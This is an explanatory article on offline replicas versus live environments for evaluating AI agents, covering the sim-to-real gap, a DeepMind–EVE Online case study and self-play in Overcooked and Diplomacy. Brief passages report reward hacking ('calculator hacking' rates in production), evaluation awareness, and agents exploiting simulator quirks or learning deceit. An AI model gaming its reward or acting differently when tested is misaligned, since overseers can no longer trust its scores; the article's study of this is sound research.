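# Simulated and live environments for studying AI behaviour: what offline replicas lose

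## What an offline replica is and what researchers trade for it

An offline replica is a copy of an environment, such as a shop, website, game world or computer network, in which researchers run an AI agent apart from the people and systems of the original. Researchers can restart a replica, run it thousands of times and let the agent wreck it, none of which they can do in a working shop or network. In exchange, they risk that a finding from the copy will not hold in the original.

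*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes a test made by Andon Labs in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The company also put real machines in offices, and had seven there by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025). Language models chose the stock, prices and suppliers for these machines, and customers sent the models requests over Slack, a workplace chat program. The job is nominally the same in both settings, but people in an office can make unplanned requests that a simulated customer's program would not allow.

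An AI agent is a model running in a loop. The model picks an action, software carries it out, and the result becomes input for the next choice. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write this system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the surrounding software that handles prompts, memory, tools and permissions. E is the environment, which determines what the agent can observe, which actions it can take, what those actions change and what follows from them. U is the user or institution that delegates the task. A live environment is the original E, with real people, real counterparties and lasting consequences. A replica replaces that environment with a copy, and often replaces U as well, as in a simulated shop where nobody has entrusted the agent with any money.

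### Four kinds of replica

Replicas differ most in what happens at the moment the agent acts.

A sandbox runs the original software on an isolated machine. WebArena, a set of web tasks, works this way. *BunshinRL* (2026) describes a set-up for training agents in which a shopping site and its database run in the same container (a sealed-off bundle of programs) as the agent's browser. When the agent puts a kettle in the basket, the site's own code runs and updates the database, so the agent gets the software's real response. But nothing is shipped if the agent places an order, and there are no other shoppers buying from the same stock.

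A log replay plays back recorded events regardless of what the agent does. This works as long as the agent's choice would not have changed what came next, and it gets steadily worse as the agent leaves the recorded path. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) allows replayed human decisions as one way to fill a human role in a test, provided researchers "do not infer unseen human responses". For example, a log of a manager approving a £40 purchase doesn't show what she would have done with a £400 one.

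Other replicas contain simulated participants, which are programs, usually language models, that play customers, colleagues or rivals and react to the agent. Researchers use them because, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes, real human interaction at the scale of an evaluation is slow and expensive. But each reaction is a guess about how people behave. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulated customer who always cooperates makes an agent look more reliable than it is, while an over-literal or hostile one makes it look worse. If the agent and the customers come from the same family of models, they may also share biases. Wang and colleagues recommend rerunning such a test with a different simulated participant or justifying the original one against human evidence. In self-play, the extreme case, the agent trains or competes against copies of itself.

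An environment fork starts from a live deployment. Researchers copy its state at one moment, keep the history up to that point and simulate everything afterwards. The term comes from software. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for managing agents' state, defines a fork as a new branch of an environment from a saved state, while the source branch carries on independently. Forking a sandbox is routine, but forking a live deployment is harder because the copy does not include the customers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI come close to a live fork in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed, cut each one after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The simulation stops after that reply, so they did not have to invent the user's response.

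Tests often mix simulated and live parts. Wang and colleagues sketch a factory study with a human planner, a company database that the agent can read but not change, simulated machines and one physical robot. Such a test can't be called realistic or unrealistic as a whole, so it makes more sense to ask what produces the response in each part.

### The trade

Being able to reset a replica sounds like a convenience, but a good deal of experimental method depends on it. Language models vary from run to run, so one run says little, while a hundred runs from the same starting point give a distribution. A saved state allows something stronger. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator in which researchers save the complete state in the middle of a run, restore it into two branches, change one thing in one branch and compare the outcomes. The simulator is deterministic,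 so the two branches share an identical past down to the last bit, and only the change can explain a later difference. (With a language model making the decisions, researchers also have to repeat each branch, because the model's own randomness can produce a difference too.)

The researcher can also see what would be hidden in a live setting, such as how much customers would have been willing to pay. Simulation can be faster and cheaper too. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, mention simulators in which agents gather decades of experience in days. The agent's mistakes also hurt no outsiders, so *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends simulation wherever real side effects would be unacceptable.

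Offline replicas lose some of the complexity of human behaviour. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) observes that simulators usually reduce humans to simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions, because actual human behaviour depends on context and is often irrational. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) adds that simulated data tends to lack the noise and rare events of real operation, and that artificial noise seldom makes up for this.

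Replicas also tend to lack institutional depth, meaning the laws, organisations, procedures, norms and reputations that constrain an agent and respond to it. Wang and colleagues describe two failures that a replica could miss as a result. In one, a travel agent program gets its client to the right city but buys the ticket without the required approval. In the other, a program rescues a production schedule and meets the delivery date but leaves an obligation to a supplier unresolved. A replica that checks only whether the client arrived and the goods shipped would record both as successes. Researchers can build approvals and creditors into a replica, and Wang and colleagues propose a format for doing so, though their examples are constructed and they have not yet validated the method empirically. But researchers have to think of each institution beforehand, whereas a live environment already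 contains them.

Live environments also change while the agent works, and actions in them have lasting consequences. Replicas are useful because researchers can reset them, but resetting erases the consequences of what the agent did. A live operator can refund a customer, but the refund has its own effects, and the customer still remembers the original mistake.

Live settings have severe drawbacks too. According to Wang and colleagues' comparison, researchers can save, reset, fork and exactly replay a software world, but they usually cannot reset a physical setting and can never fork or replay one. The owner of a real shop cannot hold the customers constant while changing the prices, which makes it harder to tell what caused a result. If profits fall in the week that the operator installs a new model, the model may be worse, or the office may have emptied for a holiday, or a human helper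 may have restocked late. In Zhu and Cai's notation, M, H, E and U can all change at once, and a single history is not enough to separate their effects.

### External validity and the sim-to-real gap

External validity is how far a finding holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists what a reasonable AI evaluation needs for external validity, including several families of models, conditions close to deployment, and results that hold when the set-up changes. It also calls for researchers to test or control for evaluation awareness wherever it could affect results. Simulation awareness is the broader term for a model's belief, right or wrong, that its environment is a test or a simulation.

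*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) the model could process and produce, up to 50 million. A test with a small token budget would therefore understate what the same model can do with a larger one. Replicas can thus underestimate an agent's abilities as well as overestimate them.

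The sim-to-real gap is narrower than external validity. It is the difference between what an agent does or achieves in a replica and what it does or achieves in the live environment. (A result could cross from a simulated shop to the real one without any gap and still fail in the shop next door.) Many writers use the phrase for the difference between the two environments instead. Aljalbout and colleagues keep these apart. For them the "reality gap" lies between the environments, in how they behave and what the agent can perceive. The "performance gap" belongs to a particular agent:

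G = |J(replica) − J(live)|

Here J is the agent's expected total reward in each setting, with later rewards counting for less. A large reality gap does not necessarily produce a large G. For example, an agent that can handle slippery floors will do well even if the simulator's friction is wrong.

The idea comes from evolutionary robotics, in which researchers breed robot controllers by selection over many generations. Because this is slow on hardware, they bred controllers in simulation and moved the best ones onto robots, where they tended to behave differently. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, tested whether a careful simulation could avoid the problem. They modelled the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, using measured parameters, and evolved controllers that avoided obstacles or sought light. The controllers behaved broadly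 the same way on the real robot, and the match was best when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise. Selection adds to the problem because it rewards whatever scores well. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) notes that it therefore tends to exploit features of the simulation that the real world lacks. The same pressure acts on any agent that learns inside a replica.

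Even in a digital world, with no friction or sensors, a replica differs from the real system. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop of 25 specialists, discusses programs that learn by trial and error to defend a computer network. They learn in a replica because few organisations would permit trial and error on a network they depend on. The paper divides the resulting gap in two. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, with its users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap arises when designers turn the defence of that network into a task that a learning program can take in. A simulated shop has the same parts, and the right-hand column gives an invented example of each.

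| Source of the gap | In network defence | In a simulated shop |
|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation: network and hosts | Layout, services and traffic | Stock, payments and deliveries |
| Virtualisation: users and threats | Ordinary staff, and intruders who adapt | Customers, suppliers and swindlers |
| Modelling: sequence | Cutting constant activity into time steps | Deciding once a day, or at every message |
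| Modelling: observation | The logs and alerts that the agent reads | Past sales, or the true level of demand |
| Modelling: action | The commands that it can issue | Choosing from a price list, or writing any email |
| Modelling: reward | Penalties for compromised machines | Profit alone, or profit less complaints |

Hicks and colleagues say that training on a production network with real users and attackers would close the virtualisation gap completely. The modelling gap would remain, because someone would still have to decide what the agent sees and what earns it points. A common modelling error is the "magic" observation, such as a flag taken straight from the simulator's memory that marks a machine as compromised. Such hidden state is very useful to the researcher, but letting the agent see it is a defect, because no real defender could. An example of the virtualisation gap is a replica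 without ordinary users, which can produce a defender that stops the attackers but also cuts off everyone else's traffic, because doing so harmed no one during training.

### Four claims that a replica might support

How much any of this matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

The easiest claim to support is that a behaviour can occur, because one clear instance is enough. A crude replica may supply that instance if it is faithful in whatever the behaviour relies on. Kadian and colleagues found navigation agents that had learned to slide along walls after hitting them, which let them take short cuts through places where no robot could go. The sliding occurred in simulation, but it was not evidence that robots would do the same, because robots stop when they hit a wall. Failure to find a behaviour is even weaker evidence, because the replica may lack something the behaviour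 requires, such as a person to bribe.

How often a behaviour occurs is a much harder question, and Zhu and Cai warn against inferring a frequency from a demonstration. A rate depends on how often each situation arises, so the replica needs the right mix of situations as well as the right responses. Testers who pick prompts for their difficulty deliberately depart from that mix. Williams and colleagues instead sampled ordinary user traffic evenly, forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for the model GPT-5.4, and compared the forecasts with production after release. Even with real conversations, some forecasts were far off. The largest error was for what they call calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (earning a good score by unintended means). They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate in production was 35.2. Users' requests had not changed enough to explain the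 difference. Most of the largest errors came from mismatches between the simulated and production environments, and a perfect match would have reduced the worst error from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold.

To say which of two agents is better, a researcher can tolerate wrong scores as long as the order is right. A simulator that took ten points off every agent would be useless for rates and perfect for this. The way to find out is a paired test, which runs the same agent on the same tasks in both the replica and the live environment. Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory in 3D, built its replica and ran nine navigation models in both. Under the settings of a 2019 competition, success in the simulator barely tracked success on the robot, with a correlation of 0.18. On a score that also rewards short paths, 9 of the 36 possible pairs of models changed places. After the researchers adjusted the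 simulator, the correlation for success rose to 0.844 and the reversals on the path score fell to 5. (They chose the settings that raised the correlation, so the higher figure probably flatters the simulator a little.)

Correlation between simulated and real results is an imperfect guide to whether a simulation ranks agents in the right order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), on robot models that take in images and instructions, cautions that correlation becomes unstable when the agents perform about equally well in reality. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore also reports a measure based on each agent's worst misranking, weighted by the real difference in performance, so swapping two nearly equal agents has little effect. With paired results, a few real trials can also help correct many simulated ones, as in the SureSim method described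 in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

Replicas have their clearest advantage in explaining why an agent did something, which requires yet another kind of fidelity. A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and researchers can run both only in a world they can fork. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, two branches share one history up to the fork, so researchers can attribute later differences to the changes they scheduled after it.

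*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) considers experiments that freeze the state of the world and edit only the history that the agent sees. For example, if a shop agent ordered 500 cans by mistake and then made a string of bad decisions, researchers could delete the mistake from its record and rerun from there. This isolates the effect of what the agent reads about its own past. But the 500 cans are still in the storeroom, so the agent now faces a combination of record and stock that could not have come about. To measure the whole effect of the mistake, researchers have to fork the run before the order. Even then, they have explained the agent's behaviour only in the replica. If no simulated customer ever complains, forking can't show what effect complaints would have had.

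## EVE Online: a persistent game world copied without its players

EVE Online is a science-fiction game in which people fly spaceships, mine ore, manufacture and trade goods, and fight over territory. It opened in May 2003, and its players share one continuous universe, called New Eden, whereas many online games run separate copies side by side. Tom's Hardware, in *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions in quarter-million-player MMORPG*, puts its audience at 200,000 to 300,000 people a month. Most of what happens within the developers' ships, map and rules comes from the players. They form alliances, seize star systems and go to war for more of them, and play also involves trade, logistics and espionage, according to heise online's *"Eve Online": Google DeepMind to use Sci-Fi game as research environment*.

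Losses in the game are permanent, so a pilot whose ship blows up has to buy or build another. In *A New Era* (Hilmar, 2026), Hilmar Veigar Pétursson, chief executive of the company that makes EVE, told players that "death is a serious matter".

### The partnership and its plan

On 6 May 2026 that company, until then CCP Games, left its Korean owner in a $120 million deal and took the name Fenris Creations. It announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on the same day. According to the press release from Fenris Creations (2026), DeepMind will test its models on an offline version of EVE Online running on a local server, and Google has bought a minority stake in the studio. (The stake is worth bearing in mind, because most of the claims about EVE's value to AI research come from these two companies.)

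*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) lists four capabilities that DeepMind wants to study there. Continual learning means acquiring new skills without losing old ones. Memory means storing and finding knowledge over periods far longer than a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) can cover. According to *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of "Living Games" to the Test* (Scarr, 2026), DeepMind says that SIMA 2, its agent for playing many different games, has a fairly short memory of its interactions because it uses a small context window to respond quickly. Long-horizon planning means reasoning over weeks, months or even years. The fourth, "complex multi-agent dynamics", covers cooperation, competition, negotiation, economics and the social behaviour that emerges in large groups.

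The research begins on the offline server, without live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, another online game from the same studio, where DeepMind wants to study how humans and agents coexist. Moufarek and Bolton say the partners would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself, or its companion shooter EVE Vanguard, only when the capabilities are mature.

As of mid-October 2026, neither company appears to have published a technical description of the offline server or any result from it. In their August post, Moufarek and Bolton do not specify the tasks, the scoring rules, the number of agents, or what, if anything, will replace the missing players. Pétursson told Garratt (2026), in *For all humanity*, that he expects the work to produce papers. Until those appear, anyone judging the plan has to rely on what is known about the game itself.

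DeepMind's nearest recent result is in Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. Nobody gave the agents roles or a plan. They controlled their characters by writing 2,783 programs and coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory. They took 27 hours and 14 minutes to kill the dragon, and nearly half of that time went to destroying the ten crystals that heal it. This is decent evidence that a world without human players can test planning over about a day and some kinds of teamwork. But the agents also died 605 times, and dying that often would be ruinous in EVE.

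### What a server copy keeps

The offline version is a sandbox that runs the game's own software. That software contains the statistics of more than 350 ships (according to the game's Steam page), the map of thousands of star systems and the production chains, in which players refine ore into minerals and use blueprints to turn the minerals into ships. On a local server, the same blueprint will yield the same ship and a missile will do the same damage. The researchers can copy the world's physics exactly because it consists of code and tables, whereas a roboticist has to estimate friction.

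It is less certain that they will leave the game unaltered. In *Artificial intelligence virtual worlds and society*, the Office of the President of Iceland refers to a "specially designed version" of the game. Researchers would surely like a faster clock, because EVE's characters learn skills in real time, over weeks and months, and testing a year-long plan would take a year. Fenris has not announced any such change.

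Fenris also hasn't confirmed whether the copy includes historical data. Hilmar's statement mentions only "controlled, offline versions" with no connection to Tranquility, the live server. Tom's Hardware and Engadget (*Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online*), both drawing on a Bloomberg report, say DeepMind will start by studying player behaviour on isolated servers. An isolated server has no players unless somebody invites them, so "player behaviour" may mean recordings of past play, volunteers, or AI agents playing the game. Fenris has already let an AI system use what its players write. Moufarek and Bolton describe Aura Guidance, a help feature in which Google's Gemini model passes on answers that real players gave to beginners. That makes the use of recordings a little more plausible, but it isn't evidence that DeepMind has the trading records.

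If Fenris installs a fresh server, the agents will arrive in a universe where nobody has ever built or sold anything. If it copies Tranquility's database as of a certain day, the result is an environment fork, with every player's ships, stockpiles and open orders in place. Copying is clearly feasible, since the studio has long run a public test server, Singularity, where players try new features with copies of their own characters. But in a fork, the agents could buy only what was on sale at the moment of copying, and nobody would restock it. The game also cancels any order after 90 days at most, so within three months none of the human players' orders would remain.

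### What it leaves behind

Players in EVE organise themselves into corporations, which have members, job titles, shared hangars and a common wallet, and corporations band together into alliances. A server copy can reproduce the membership lists and permissions, but not the several thousand people willing to log on at inconvenient hours to help each other. In January 2014 an alliance missed a routine upkeep payment on a star system called B-R5RB, where it kept a staging base. Its enemies moved in, both sides called for help, and the resulting battle lasted most of a day and destroyed 75 Titans, the largest ships in the game. An offline server would enforce the same upkeep rule and register the same missed payment, but no battle would follow because there would be no players to respond.

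An offline copy would also lose the conditions that make betrayal possible. In February 2009 a director of Band of Brothers, then one of the strongest alliances in the game, defected to its rival GoonSwarm and used his permissions to disband the alliance from within. As a result, Band of Brothers lost its territory. Any copy of the software would include the command he used, but not his grievance or the years of shared play that led his colleagues to give him those permissions. An agent in an empty world could find and issue the command within minutes, but researchers would learn very little about treachery because nobody would have trusted the agent in the first place.

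A replica can copy the code for EVE's order book, in which players post offers to buy and sell at prices they choose, but it lacks the players who create the supply and demand. Players make most of the goods on sale, and other players buy them to replace ships lost in wars. Demand for ore therefore depends on how many ships are destroyed, which depends on disputes between players. The studio publishes monthly economic reports with totals for production, destruction and trade, which researchers could use to check whether an artificially populated market behaves roughly like the real one. Matching the totals would be a weak test, though, because quite different populations could produce the same volume of trade.

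Players also have some influence over the rules. Since 2008 they have elected a Council of Stellar Management, which advises the developers. In the summer of 2011, when players were protesting about expensive cosmetic items and a leaked internal newsletter on selling more of them, the studio flew the council to Reykjavík for an emergency meeting. A research server has no comparable channel unless the researchers create one, so an agent there can exploit an unpopular rule indefinitely without having to campaign to keep it.

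The studio intervenes in the economy much as a central bank or regulator would, and an offline copy preserves hardly any of this institutional depth. In 2020 the studio deliberately cut the supply of minerals, which made ships more expensive to build. Researchers could easily impose the same shortage on their own server, even a hundred times, but they would miss how interventions on the live server respond to what players do. If someone finds an unintended way to make money on Tranquility, others complain, and the studio may change the code or ban the culprit. The studio also forbids automated play, so an AI agent that logged in without special permission would be breaking the rules among players who are used to reporting bots.

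### Three ways to populate the copy

Scripted characters are the cheapest way to fill New Eden and cost almost nothing to run. EVE already has many, including pirates to fight and police who punish crimes in the safer systems. They act the same way every time, which suits controlled experiments, but a script covers only the situations its writer thought of. Moufarek and Bolton hope for game characters that adapt in ways that "scripted systems never could". An agent facing a scripted merchant will probably learn the merchant's formula and exploit it, as robot controllers learned to exploit the quirks of their simulators.

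Language-model agents can respond to unanticipated offers, negotiate, threaten and lie. *ASIWorld* (2026) describes a persistent multiplayer survival game built for such agents, in which they must secure resources, explore and compete all at once. They can act directly or write programs that keep running between calls to the model, so a trader or guard can stay active in a world that never stops without calling an expensive model every second. The benchmark evaluates each agent as a complete system of model, surrounding software, memory management and self-written programs. If someone filled EVE with such agents, the choice of software would therefore shape how the whole population behaved, and a different choice might produce a different economy.

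It is also unclear whether these agents would quarrel like people. The four in Minecraft divided up the work, shared what they learned and recovered each other's lost items, but they all ran on the same model and had the same goal, so none could gain by robbing the others. Researchers should assign conflicting goals, but if one model plays both the agent under test and its rivals, the experiment is a form of self-play. The agent may get good at predicting opponents that reason as it does. It could also learn which lies work on a language model, which is a different skill from deceiving a suspicious human alliance leader with many years of experience.

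Recorded trades avoid this problem because real people made them. A year of logs would contain panics, holidays, stupid mistakes and the effects of real wars, in the right proportions, without anyone having to imagine them. But the logs can't show how those people would have reacted to different trades.

### Selling two million units of ore

Suppose an agent has two million units of ore and sells half on Monday and half on Tuesday. The figures here are invented, in ISK, the game's currency, and they leave out taxes and fees. On Monday morning other players have posted these offers to buy:

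- 200,000 units at 20 ISK
- 300,000 units at 19 ISK
- 400,000 units at 17 ISK
- 600,000 units at 14 ISK

In a simple log replay, the recorded price of ore is 20 ISK on both Monday and Tuesday. The agent sells a million units on Monday and gets 20 million ISK. It sells another million on Tuesday for the same amount, because the replay uses prices from the original history, where nobody sold a million units.

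A live order book would fill the highest bids first. Monday's sale fills all of the orders at 20, 19 and 17, plus 100,000 units of the order at 14, so the agent receives 4.0 + 5.7 + 6.8 + 1.4 = 17.9 million ISK. The best remaining bid is 14, 30 per cent lower than before the sale. Overnight the buyers notice, and some lower their bids because they think more ore is coming. By Tuesday they are bidding for 300,000 units at 17, 400,000 at 15 and 500,000 at 13. The agent's second million units sell for 5.1 + 6.0 + 3.9 = 15.0 million ISK.

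A researcher could improve the replay by recording the whole order book instead of only the price. The replay would then simulate Monday's sale correctly. But on Tuesday the program loads the next recorded book, in which the buyers never saw the sale and have, for example, posted the same offers as before.

| Setting | Monday | Tuesday | Total (million ISK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded price | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
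| Replay of the recorded order book | 17.9 | 17.9 | 35.8 |
| Live market in which buyers respond | 17.9 | 15.0 | 32.9 |

So the price replay overstates the agent's income by about 22 per cent and the better replay by about 9 per cent. Better records removed the error in the first sale but can't remove the error in the second, because the buyers' reaction to the agent never happened, so no one could have recorded it.

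The error can also rank agents in the wrong order. A rival that sells 200,000 units a day for ten days would make 40 million ISK in the live market if buyers renewed the top order each morning, comfortably more than the agent that dumped its ore. In the price replay, both make the same amount, but the dumper makes it eight days sooner. Any score that favours early income would therefore rank the worse trader first, and training on that score in the replay would teach an agent to dump.

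The problem is worse if the agent posts its own sell offer, say at 21 ISK, and waits. The log may show that somebody bought 150,000 units at 21 that afternoon, but whether they would have bought the agent's ore depends on whether a competitor would have undercut it at 20.9. The designer of the replay has to make up a rule for this. In the live game, the competitor might instead buy the ore to resell it, or have friends ambush the agent's next delivery.

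A model trained on a large amount of trading history may still fail to predict these reactions. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests language models on worlds from the strategy game Freeciv, distinguishes forecasting what will happen next from predicting the effect of an intervention, which requires assumptions about mechanisms as well as patterns in the observed data. Among the eleven models it tested, the ranking on ordinary forecasts did not consistently match performance on interventions. A model that is excellent at predicting tomorrow's ore price could therefore still be poor at predicting the price after its own sale.

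### Can the offline copy study multi-agent dynamics?

Researchers can still study some multi-agent behaviour on an offline copy of EVE Online. If a hundred language-model agents share a private server and two groups of them fix the price of ore, then price-fixing can occur among such agents. The researchers could also restore the server to the day before the deal, remove one message and see whether the deal still forms, which is impossible on Tranquility, the live server.

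Moufarek and Bolton argue for choosing EVE because it is "a living, evolving world", with an economy and a political landscape that human beings have shaped for more than twenty years. The offline server lacks the human players who make EVE a better choice than a purpose-built game with a good market. A forked copy would at least start from the results of that history, but from then on the researchers' programs would produce the dynamics. The claim to study complex multi-agent dynamics therefore holds only for dynamics among AI agents. For negotiation, trust and competition with people, the offline stage looks more like preparation than like the study itself.

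The offline copy makes good sense as preparation. Pétursson told Garratt that the AI "needs to know the basics" first, as human beginners do, and an agent that can't yet equip a ship has little to learn from alliance politics. The sandbox also protects people from the agent. According to Tom's Hardware, the tactics players use to succeed in EVE include deceit and outright scams, and an experimental system shouldn't practise these on customers who haven't agreed to it. Mistakes would also be hard to confine in the live game. Everyone shares one universe, so an agent that wrecked a market would wreck it for everybody, and undoing the damage would mean reversing what other players had done in the meantime. Fenris, which reported over $70 million in revenue for 2025, would be risking its main product.

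Rock Paper Shotgun, in *They have the biggest bullsh\*t detectors on the planet* (2026), found no significant backlash from EVE's famously outspoken players after Pétursson and DeepMind's Adrian Bolton discussed the project on stage, but it also found the concrete plans for the game still vague. Players may accept an offline experiment without consenting to trade with, or fight, an AI agent.

The weak point of the plan is the step from offline EVE Online to EVE Frontier, where the agents meet people for the first time and also enter a different game. Pétursson compares EVE Online to a closed economy under currency controls, whereas Frontier has an open one that runs on a blockchain, and outside programmers can add features without the studio's permission. If an agent that traded well offline does badly in Frontier, the cause may be human rivals or the unfamiliar rules. Even a good result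 would be hard to interpret, since doing well in the two games requires different things.

A paired test on live Frontier and an offline copy would separate these explanations. Selling ore would be a good first task because it does limited harm and has a numerical result. The partners could also invite volunteers onto the private EVE Online server, which would add people without changing the rules. Volunteers who know the server will be wiped have less reason to protect their reputations or ships, so this would still not fully reproduce conditions on Tranquility.

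The partners have also not said how they will decide that the agents are mature enough for the live games. If they rely on offline results, they will most overrate the agents whose weaknesses only other players would expose. For example, an agent that is willing to lend its ships to strangers will lose none to theft on a server with no other players.

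## Game-playing agents that moved from self-play to human opponents and partners

The plan for EVE Online assumes that agents can learn in a world without people and meet people later. Researchers have tried this in several games by training agents against copies of themselves, then having them play against or with people. One of these agents beat the world champions at its game. Another beat top players one-on-one but was mediocre in a version of the same game where it needed other people's cooperation.

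### Why self-play can be enough in a two-player contest

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Let A be the table of payoffs to the agent, x the probabilities with which the agent picks its moves, and y the same for its opponent. The agent's expected payoff is then xᵀAy. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value v:

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = v

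A strategy x\* that reaches the maximum on the left is an equilibrium strategy. Its worst case is v, so it earns at least v on average against every possible y. In rock-paper-scissors, v is zero and x\* plays each move a third of the time. An agent that plays this way breaks even on average against any opponent, human or program, without knowing anything about people.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that sound self-play algorithms converge to a minimax strategy in two-player zero-sum games, so self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind with enough computing power and memory. Human mistakes don't lower the agent's expected score. In a small example from Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*,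 the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human blunders.

It also doesn't matter which equilibrium strategy training finds. If two separate runs produce different ones, each strategy still secures the game's value for its side when they play each other.

The guarantee has limits. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability will never lose on average, but it also can't win on average against someone who always plays rock. The guarantee also requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which a neural network trained on a large game only approximates.

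### Two partners and two conventions

Suppose two partners must each choose convention A or convention B without talking. They score 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. An agent that trains with copies of itself may settle on B and score 10 every time with them. If 20 per cent of people use B, the same agent will score an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 with human partners.

| Agent's habit | Score with its own copies | Average score with people |
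|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 8 |
| Always B | 10 | 2 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 5 |

The first two agents have the same self-play score, although one scores four times as high with people. The coin-tosser comes closest to the zero-sum guarantee, because it averages 5 with any partner and no other strategy has a better worst case. But self-play training will move away from it, since two copies that agree on any choice score 10.

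The example doesn't account for people learning. If a human partner notices the agent's habit after one round and switches to B, the pair averages (2 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 9.2 over ten rounds. With a simulated participant that never adapts, the average would stay at 2.

Real conventions can be much stranger than A and B. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

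The same problem arises in games with more than two players, even when the total winnings are fixed, because two players can gain together at the expense of a third. To do so, they need a shared understanding of how to cooperate. Self-play did produce superhuman play in six-player poker, but *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this may be because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

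### Overcooked: a human partner in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both then receive the same 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens, including some so cramped that the cooks kept bumping into each other and one in which neither cook could make and serve soup alone.

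Researchers trained one agent by self-play and another within a population of agents. For a third, they used recordings of people playing a cooking game together, about 16 games per kitchen. They trained a small network to imitate the people in half of these recordings, then trained the third agent to work with that network. They trained a second network to imitate the people in the other half and used it as the simulated participant in the tests.

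The agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the simulated participant. The agent that had practised with an imitator did much better with that participant. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with human data beat the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation.

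Carroll and colleagues guess that the people adapted to the agents. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving hatch even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. In another kitchen, agents moved as if traffic could go round in only one direction, and kept colliding with their partner until the human gave up. The simulated participant couldn't adapt in either way, so the self-play agents did worse with it than with real partners.

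When a person and an agent play as partners, they share a score, so if the person works around an inflexible agent, the agent gets credit for the person's effort. Someone who wants an agent to be helpful should probably also measure how much each partner adapted to the other.

### Diplomacy: the same method in two versions of a game

Diplomacy provides a cleaner comparison, because researchers could keep the map and most of the rules while changing the number of players. In the full board game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player with 18 wins. Players reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" form, players can't talk, so they must guess each other's intentions from their moves.

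Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained the agent DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, it played 26 games against top human players, who could first practise against it as often as they liked. DORA's average score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of luck.

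In the seven-player game, an agent as good as its opponents should average a score of one seventh, or 14.3 per cent. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, scored 11 per cent, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. Both fell short of an equal share when outnumbered, DORA by less. The researchers also trained a second DORA with a different random seed, which changes only the chance events during training. One DORA among six copies from the other run scored between 3 and 8 per cent. Although the two had learned by an identical method, each played poorly among copies of the other, just as two agents might if they had settled on different conventions.

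The 2021 paper had no human players in its seven-player tests. The following year, Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The researchers paid people by the hour, so nobody earned more by colluding. They had already tested the same agents against a mixed population of programs, so comparing the two sets of results is close to a paired test in which only the other players and some of the playing conditions changed.

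| Agent | Training | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play tied to human play | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play tied more loosely | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 |

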